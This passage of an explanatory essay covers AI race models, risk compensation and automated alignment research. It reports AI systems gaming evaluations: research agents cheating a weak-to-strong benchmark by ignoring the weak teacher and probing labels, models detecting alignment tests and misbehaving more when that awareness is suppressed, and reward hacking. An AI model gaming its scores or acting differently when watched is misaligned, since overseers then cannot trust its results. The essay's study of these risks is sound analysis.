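The developers in the models discussed so far are mathematical strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

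A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the version of the game. Winners who had chosen Unsafe less often faced a proportionally lower risk. Losers always kept what they had earned along the way.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matching evolutionary model, at its main settings, gives 99% Unsafe choices at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices changed far less with risk, so it would be a mistake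 to treat the model's thresholds as points at which real developers suddenly change their behavior.

The rival's previous choice mattered much more. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, at least in some situations. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). Without players' first-round choices, the increase is 27% and no longer significant (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared or slightly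 reversed.

The rules also gave players who expected to lose a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. Unsafe earned them more in every round, and only winners could suffer the setback. The result might therefore reflect fear of falling behind, or players sensibly trying to earn more. A real developer that is losing may be less free to take risks, because its system could cause a disaster even if it isn't first.

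Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the researchers told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The incentives were the same in both cases, so the rules of the race alone don't determine how a player responds to falling behind. The models may not have understood the game well. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules almost perfectly but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

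The experiment with people can't show what a smaller speed penalty would do, because Unsafe was always 1.5 times as fast as the safe option. One Unsafe choice put a player half a step ahead of a careful rival, which was enough to win the whole prize. If Unsafe were only 1.1 times as fast (s = 1.1), the lead would be a tenth of a step. If people react to the size of the gap, a smaller penalty should make them calmer, but if they react to being behind at all, it may make little difference until luck or a shared prize gives the slower player a real chance of winning something.

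## Developers who spend safety gains on more speed

In the race models so far, cheaper safety changed how much a developer gave up by being careful, but the developer still built the same system. In practice, a developer that can make today's system safe at a tenth of the old cost might use the saving to build a more powerful one that it would previously have thought too dangerous. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety improvement has made each step less dangerous.

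### Evidence from cars

In a classic 1975 study, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that US law required in cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that the devices had almost no effect on total deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers with better protection drove less carefully.

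Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no sign of the effect.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every US state and found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more reckless. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2023 and found 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, according to FORRT's *The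 Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

Some drivers seem to speed more when their cars have safety systems. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched a year of Israeli speeding tickets to 2.6 million cars. Car models that warned drivers about drifting out of lane, following too closely or approaching pedestrians got roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than models that didn't. The difference appeared only among drivers prone to other violations, and it may partly reflect who buys such cars.

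In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) doubt that most research of this kind can measure the effect. Police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, and people in driving simulators risk nothing. Statewide totals avoid both problems, but researchers can use them to answer only a few questions.

The evidence for a large effect is strongest in motor racing. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes research by Pope and Tollison (2010) on NASCAR, the American stock car series, where better protection for drivers came with more accidents per race. A racing driver may win by going slightly faster, which is a larger reward than the few minutes an ordinary driver saves by speeding. AI developers are more like racing drivers in this respect, so the reassuring results from ordinary roads may not apply to them.

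### When safety work backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of risk compensation in AI, with one developer and no rivals. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses C, which represents how capable and how widely deployed its AI is. A disaster is worth 0 to the developer and a world without AI is worth k, so if k is positive, the developer would rather have no AI than a disaster. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the developer, so a deployment that goes well is worth C + k.

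In the basic model, the chance of avoiding disaster (the survival function) is e^(−C/S). This chance is 1 if the developer deploys nothing, falls as C rises, and increases with more safety work. The developer picks the C that maximizes e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Increasing C raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success at a proportional rate of 1/S. If S is at least k, the developer stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−(1 − k/S)). If S is less than k, the developer deploys nothing.

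Suppose AI labor makes safety work ten times cheaper, so that S rises from 2 to 20:

| Value of a world without AI (k) | Capability chosen, before and after | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (better than a disaster) | 1, then 19 | 39% | 61% |
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 2, then 20 | 63% | 63% |
| −1 (worse than a disaster) | 3, then 21 | 78% | 65% |

Safety work backfires in the first row, has no effect in the second and helps in the third. The first row is the most realistic, since few people think a world without AI would be as bad as a disaster. If the developer in that row had kept its capability at 1, the chance of disaster would have fallen from 39% to 5%.

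The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 7.7 because it gets far more out of AI when things go well. The choice hurts people who would give up more of AI's benefits than the developer would to avoid a disaster, and the developer doesn't consult them.

Safety work backfires here because it encourages the developer to build more capability. With this survival function, doubling safety work (S) lets the developer double capability (C) at exactly the same risk. A developer that already has something to lose increases C by even more than that, so its risk rises.

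Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice. It takes time to build a more capable system, and the risk is lower in the meantime. The benefits of capability also run out eventually. Suppose k is 1 and C can't go above 4. As S rises from 2 to 5, the chance of disaster rises from 39% to 55%. C is then at its limit, so further increases in S lower the risk, and at S = 20 the chance is 18%.

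Early safety gains in aviation similarly increased the total number of crashes, because they made planes safe enough for wide use. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in them. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

A legal cap on capability would have the same effect as a natural limit. If a rule held C at 1, the developer would have to take the whole gain as safety. For this reason, Trammell suggests combining safety work with a cap.

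Whether safety work backfires therefore depends on how much fear of disaster is holding developers back. Trammell thought in 2024 that it wasn't holding them back much. If so, safety work at the time mostly reduced risk, as people hoped. He expected developers to offset more of the safety gains with speed once they could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks.

Overrating safety work also does harm in the model. If the developer in the first row thinks S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. The chance of disaster is then 78% at S = 2 and 86% at S = 20. Undetected mistakes in automated safety research could cause this kind of error.

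### Adding a rival

The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe (2022), adds competition. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. The group asks why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are still as risky as before.

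Each level of safety limits how much performance a developer can achieve. After the breakthrough in automated safety research, a developer can have the same performance with less risk, or better performance with the same risk. A developer with no rivals might choose some of both. In a race, better performance also helps it win, and its rivals have the same breakthrough and the same reason to use it for performance.

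A simple contest with invented numbers shows how developers can lose the entire safety gain. Two developers each choose a performance level C, and their chances of winning are proportional to it. The winner's system is safe with probability e^(−C/S), as in Trammell's model. A safe win is worth 1, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. At equilibrium each developer chooses C = S/2, so the chance of disaster is 39% whatever S is. If safety research raises S tenfold, both developers build systems ten times as capable and neither gets ahead. With five developers the chance of disaster is 55%, also for any S. A developer with no rival would take almost no risk, because in this contest extra performance is useful only for winning.

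If nobody can build anything above C = 4, the two developers stop offsetting safety gains once they reach that limit. The chance of disaster stays at 39% until S reaches 8, then falls to 18% at S = 20. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model, where small safety gains may not reduce risk at first, but every gain makes developers safer once they reach a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when developers are careless, because they are already at the boundary.

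This also explains why reducing the slowdown from safety worked so well in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a developer's score can never exceed its capability, even if it abandons safety completely. Once safety slows developers very little, they are all close to their maximum scores and can gain almost no speed by cutting it. If developers can always go faster by accepting more risk, reducing the slowdown tenfold may achieve nothing.

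Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would make a real race more dangerous. Such an increase in danger depends on the improvement working at every level of performance and on a particular formula for who wins. Trammell's basic model also makes the first assumption, so a technique that works only on weaker systems should backfire less. It is more plausible that extra speed would cancel only part of the safety gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a calibrated race model to estimate how much competition matters.

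### Rivals who are holding back

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the same research program, gives a more specific condition under which safety work backfires. It models two rival states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits may eventually master the technology and use it without danger, but its rival may win first.

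In one of their examples, losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The states' behavior depends on the danger of the most powerful version each can build:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.

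If safety research cuts the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 15% and the model's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 16%. Even if research cut the danger to 5%, the chance of disaster would still be slightly higher than before, because states that had been waiting would deploy immediately.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that risk compensation reduces or reverses the benefit of safety work when rivals aren't already deploying the riskiest versions. If they are, making those versions safer simply lowers the risk. Bitter enemies are more likely to have deployed the riskiest versions already, so safety research is more likely to help in a race between them, although that race is more dangerous to begin with.

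They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make the powerful version much safer, or work on a weaker version so that states will choose it instead. Trammell similarly prefers work on medium-capability systems that developers were going to deploy anyway. Waiting could do harm, though, if rivals were not actually holding back.

The evolutionary model has a similar jump in risk when the chance of disaster from carelessness falls below 78%, its threshold for a speed penalty of 1.5. If safety research cuts that chance from 80% to 70%, carelessness spreads, and the typical developer's risk rises from almost zero to 70%.

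People don't seem to react this sharply. In the online race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose Unsafe only slightly more often at the lowest risk level than at the highest. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rates would have had about a 50% chance of a setback at the highest level and 6% at the lowest. The extra Unsafe choices therefore offset less than one percentage point of the safety gain. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the stakes were small and a setback hurt only the player who caused it.

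### A fixed budget or a fixed risk

Developers also differ in what they hold constant when safety requires giving up less usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) distinguishes improving safety techniques, which gives a developer more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, from increasing its safety budget, the total usefulness it is willing to give up. For example, if employees threatened to quit unless their company took more precautions, the company might agree to any changes they wanted up to a fixed total cost. The employees would then ask for the changes that reduce risk most for the money.

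A company that always gives up 10% of its speed for precautions can take ten times as many if each one slows it only a tenth as much. With Trammell's survival function and a starting point of capability C = 1 and safety S = 2, its capability stays at 1 and the chance of disaster falls from 39% to 5%.

Another company might decide how much risk it will accept, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a risk tolerance, and then go as fast as it can within that limit. If the same precautions reduce its speed by 1% instead of 10%, this company takes no further precautions and uses the gain to go faster. With the same survival function and starting point, it could also raise its capability from 1 to 10 and still have a 39% chance of disaster. Easier safety work then speeds up the company without reducing the danger to everyone else.

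A law could make every developer behave like the second company by capping the risk of AI takeover at a certain percentage per year. Redwood Research mentions this possibility but doubts it will happen. It expects companies to impose risks of around 10 or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those numbers would do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a law did set one, Redwood would expect companies' risk assessments to be wrong. A company could then use its apparent safety gains to move faster and appear to stay under the cap while increasing the actual risk.

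Some developers may go faster for good reasons. Redwood describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which cares about safety but may think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. When its system becomes safer, it might sensibly use part of the gain to stay ahead. Redwood also argues that making this developer more capable leads it to spend more on safety, since extra speed becomes less valuable the more it has. The effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to other companies.

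Redwood thinks developers may instead do much of their safety work in response to outside pressure, choosing whatever best satisfies the people complaining. Regulators, staff and the public may care about different things, and the measures they like best may not reduce risk the most. For these developers, making a technique ten times cheaper helps only if someone is pressing them to use it.

### What buyers notice

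The main reason to think competition could help safety is that customers ask for some kinds of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about how things could go wrong, accepts that competition doesn't always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have benefits of their own. Rinehart is more optimistic and thinks the race to release models has already made them more aligned.

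His main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to get it to deceive, flatter, sabotage or otherwise misbehave. A second model scores the results. Leike said this gave his team at Anthropic its first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning it could make a change, check the score and keep what worked. Scores improved substantially at Anthropic during 2025, and Rinehart reports significant progress at Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. Models also became more capable over the same period, so these companies didn't have to choose between capability and alignment.

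But a better score doesn't rule out risk compensation. A model that misbehaves half as often could still do more damage if its developer gives it ten times as much unsupervised work. Rinehart himself says the trend isn't guaranteed to continue through the next large jump in capability.

How much competition helps also depends on which failures buyers can see. They notice code that doesn't run, an agent that deletes the wrong files, or a model that ignores instructions. These failures cost them money, so a developer that fixes them should win customers. Sycophancy is harder to notice, because a customer may enjoy the flattery and not realize that the advice was bad.

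Buyers are unlikely to notice a model that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is checking, or a subtle flaw in code that nobody exploits for years. They also can't see what a model does inside the company that built it, where it might sabotage safety research before anyone outside has used it. A buyer may also choose a model despite knowing that it would help someone else build a weapon, because the harm would mostly fall on other people.

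Fixing the visible failures can also increase exposure to the hidden ones. Customers who rarely see mistakes will give a system more access and check its work less often, which raises C in Trammell's model even if the developer makes no effort to go faster. Automated auditors can look for hidden failures too, but customers can reward a developer for fixing them only if the developer publishes the results.

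## When the same AI labor also speeds capability research

Developers can use most automated researchers for capability work as well as safety work, but in the race models so far, AI labor mostly makes safety cheaper and leaves capability research unchanged. That would be realistic only if AI systems turned out to be much better at safety research than at other AI research.

### Cheaper safety, or cheaper everything

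Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy an input and split it between safety and performance. Their input is computing power, but AI labor fits the same formulas because it runs on computing power. A developer that puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety gets:

- performance p = B·X_p^β
- safety s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of research, while α and β measure how well each kind responds to more input. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 0, a more powerful system is no harder to make safe. θ could be negative where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars.

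Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, the losers get nothing, and every developer loses d if there is a disaster. Each unit of input costs r.

AI labor that helps only with safety research raises A, so developers get more safety from the same input. If it helps with all research, it lowers r instead, and developers buy more input for both safety and performance. Suppose both inputs grow by a factor of c. The extra safety input multiplies s by c^α, while the extra performance input multiplies p by c^β, which divides s by c^(θβ). Together they multiply s by c^(α − θβ), so s rises only if θ is below α/β.

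In their main illustration, Jensen and colleagues set α and β to 0.5. Ten times the input for both safety and capability research then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.78 if θ is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and multiplies them by 0.56 if θ is 1.5. A developer that started with a 20% chance of causing a disaster would end up at 12%, 20% or 31%, respectively.

Developers might also change how they split the input. Jensen and colleagues solved the game numerically for many settings and found that cheaper inputs still make identical developers safer only if θ is below α/β. They didn't prove this, but there is a short derivation for two identical developers if only the winner can cause a disaster and d is 0. Let R be the chance of disaster.

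- More safety input pays off only in the half of races that the developer wins, so it spends rX_s = αR(1 − R)/2 on safety.
- More performance raises the chance of winning but also the chance of disaster, so it spends rX_p = β(1 − R)(1 − 2θR)/4 on performance.

Putting both into the safety formula gives

(1 − R)^(1 − α + θβ) · (1 − 2θR)^(θβ) / R^(1 + α) = constant · A · B^(−θ) · r^(θβ − α).

If α is at most 1 and θ is not negative, the left side falls as R rises, so anything that increases the right side makes the race safer. Raising A always increases the right side, but lowering r increases it only if θ is below α/β.

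With α and β at 0.5 and a 20% chance of disaster to begin with, the equilibrium risk becomes:

| How much harder safety gets with performance (θ) | All research ten times cheaper | Only safety research ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 13% |

The first column changes less than the earlier figures because developers adjust their spending. When θ is 1.5, they respond to the growing danger by moving money from performance to safety. When θ is 0.5, they move some from safety to performance. They also use part of the gain to go faster when only safety gets cheaper. If they had kept their spending the same, the risk would have fallen to 7% in every row.

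So a lot depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues don't estimate. They note that researchers know far less about how safety scales with computing power than about how performance does. They do mention an encouraging finding that language models trained to be helpful and harmless improve on both at similar rates as they get larger. But a chatbot that refuses harmful requests more often may still be hard to control once it can do a researcher's job, so the finding is weak evidence about θ for the systems people worry about most.

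### When one developer has it and its rivals don't

Jensen and colleagues also considered the case where one developer gets cheap inputs and its rival keeps paying full price. Unless θ is low, the chance of a safe outcome falls at first, for much the same reason as before. As the favored developer's price falls further, that chance rises again and approaches 100%. The rival can no longer compete, so the favored developer can stop worrying about speed and use its cheap inputs for safety.

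This depends on an assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that developers want performance only in order to win. A developer that also wants a better system for its own sake would keep trying to improve it. Trammell's developer had no rivals and still used safety gains to increase capability.

Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that safety can be especially poor when one developer is slightly ahead, because the laggard may give up safety to catch up. Helping the more careful developer can therefore backfire. If one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is usually better to give the cheap inputs to its rival, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the two differ only moderately in how careful they are, it may be better to help the less careful one, since the careful one won't give up as much safety to keep up.

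Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The same reasoning would apply to a company that rents out AI researchers. If it could tell safety work from capability work and charged less for safety work, it would raise A instead of lowering r.

### Which side speeds up more

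AI labor is unlikely to help both kinds of research equally. In the equation above, suppose AI labor makes each unit of capability input do the work of g units. The chance of disaster then stays the same if each unit of safety input does the work of g^(θβ/α) units. If g is 10 and α equals β, each unit of safety input must do the work of 3.2 units when θ is 0.5, 10 units when θ is 1 and 32 units when θ is 1.5.

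Owen Cotton-Barratt has described how this requirement might change over time. Unlike most technologies, AI may affect how easy it is to make safe, because it may help people do research and negotiate treaties. If it automates capability research faster than safety research, developers need to accept a higher alignment tax to stay safe. If safety research gets ahead, a lower tax is enough. AI might also help developers or governments coordinate, which would let them accept a higher tax, but only if that help arrives before they need it.

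He expects the required tax to be low at first, rise to a peak, and then fall:

- Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential disaster. They would struggle to build an independent base of power, and the companies running them would be watching for signs of trouble.
- Mildly or moderately superintelligent systems are much more dangerous, and the methods for aligning them may still be immature. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak is probably here.
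- By the time systems are strongly superintelligent, earlier ones will probably have worked out much of the theory. Developers may also have learned to build minds that reason safely by design and need little supervision.

The middle period is also when one kind of research is most likely to get far ahead of the other, because AI might be superhuman at some research and still poor at the rest. Before it, automation itself advances at human speed, which limits how large the gap can grow. After it, AI can probably do both kinds of work well, and the balance depends mostly on how people divide computing power between them. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and safety research could be the side that gets ahead.

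*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that capability research will get ahead of safety research, mainly because its results are easier to score. An AI system can run code or check a proof and find out at once whether it succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best models went from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction have no comparable score.

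Models can often recognize alignment tests. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal of this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more. An automated researcher that tries thousands of ideas and keeps whatever scores best could therefore produce a model that is good at spotting tests.

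Alignment researchers also have to decide how a system should behave, for example when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders. Lermen argues that capability researchers can mostly avoid such questions.

People could settle such questions and check the results, but there would be far too much to check. By Lermen's rough estimate, 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 100 million words a day. Capability researchers can judge much of this output by benchmark scores, but safety researchers would need an AI overseer they could trust, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

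I find the argument about scoring fairly convincing for the near future, although AI agents have already beaten human researchers on some alignment problems that can be scored. Cotton-Barratt suspects that an AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could use its own judgment instead of relying on simple metrics. But he thinks this would happen as AI approaches strong superintelligence, after the most dangerous period.

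A better reply is that easy scoring may help capability research less than Lermen expects. An AI system can use a benchmark to check whether its code works, but a company can't use one to find out which ideas will still work in a training run a thousand times larger. Testing that takes chips and time. Safety research can also lag somewhat without making things worse if θ is below 1. In the example above, with θ at 0.5, a threefold gain in safety research almost makes up for a tenfold gain in capability research.

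### How much faster capability research has become

Evidence from late 2026 partly supports this reply. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the research, with people still involved.

According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI already writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

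The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI can contribute to every project without making the average project much faster. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then takes 64% as long as before, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to guide most of the changes. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks after the report, and the lab's faster releases may have other causes, such as infrastructure spending. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on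 infrastructure this year.

Other measurements are also mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), an early evaluation for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that it cannot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's AI research but perform unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models for the evaluation organization METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

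So the gain in capability research has probably been far smaller than the tenfold gain in the table. But even with a gain of 1.6, if θ is 1.5 and α equals β, safety research would have to become twice as productive to keep the risk the same. The gain may also grow quickly. Lermen argues that capability research improves the systems that do it, so its speed could rise exponentially unless slow experiments, limited hardware or a shortage of new ideas holds it back. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

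### When chips are scarce

Jensen and colleagues assume that developers can buy as much input as they like at a given price. In practice, a developer has a limited number of chips in any month, however cheap AI labor becomes, and it needs them both to run its AI researchers and to carry out their experiments.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. In the model, a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, so the extra has to come from capability research or customers. At full speed, the shares are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and its stock of chips doubles every six months.

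The danger is a permanent loss of control over AI. Half of the risk comes from the months the lab spends at each level of capability, and half from moving up to new levels. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard (the rate at which control is lost, given that it hasn't been lost yet).

A regulator then makes the lab do more safety research. It allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. In most of the best policies below, customers give up all the extra computing power:

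| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Customers pay, up to eleven changes | 50% | over a third at first, then falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

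Doing the safety work early helps because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips at that point and weaker models to serve. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best policy that diverts compute from customers lowers it to 14%. The total hazard falls by nearly half in both the 25% and 75% cases.

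Gan makes clear that these percentages are judgments. The 75% is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25% is a lower alternative. The example also gives a 40% risk under stricter safety rules. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. So the model assumes from the outset that a year of safety research is very valuable. It also assumes that the danger ends once the lab reaches the final level of capability.

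The returns to extra chips are more modest. Half of the lab's safety learning comes from sources that need no dedicated computing power, such as studying its own deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, raises the safety yield (the knowledge that a month of safety research adds) by only 36%.

Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so each chip cuts the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers. But it also delays the better models that customers are waiting for and the day when the lab can stop capability research and turn those chips over to customers. If customers could use all of those chips, they lose less by giving up some of their own now. If they could use none of them, as in the last row of the table, they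 lose less when the chips come from capability research.

The answer also depends on the share the lab already spends on capability research. If that share is above about 64%, the extra chips should come from capability research, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so Anthropic may still be below the threshold. But the figure suggests that a leading lab could free up the chips for safety by slowing its capability research a little, without taking any from its customers.

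A lab in a race might not want to do either. Gan models a single regulated lab and represents rivals only by a rule that no milestone may slip by more than 12 months. The customer-funded policies cause no delay, but a careless rival could also take chips from its own customers and use them for capability research. Gan doesn't consider this, but by the model's equations, a rival that moved ten percentage points of its computing power this way would finish in about 17 months instead of 18. The careful lab would face a speed penalty of about 1.06 and would have given up revenue it might need for more chips.

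Slowing capability research is also worthwhile only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking a chip from capability research reduces the hazard less than taking one from customers, because the lab learns little during the delay and spends longer running dangerous systems.

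## What automated safety researchers have achieved

Gan had to guess how productive safety research would be. In 2026, Anthropic ran two experiments that measured how productive AI agents were on alignment problems where a computer could score the results. The agents outperformed people in both.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

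In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this setup to teach a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared findings and code. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

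The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at checking math answers but only 0.47 at checking code, which was still double the researchers' own result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made the model worse at code. Wen and colleagues tried just one method, a top performer, on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also warn that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

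Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether their score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheats they caught but hadn't predicted any of them.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second experiment, published in August 2026, covered more problems and tested more thoroughly whether the solutions carried over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

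A run began with four agents surveying published research. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and describes its training objective and data in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
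3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, usually on three to five benchmarks, and posts the result for the other agents to build on.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closes. A method that fails to improve even one of the benchmarks scores zero. Chen and colleagues later applied the winning methods to larger models, and these were the results:

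| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
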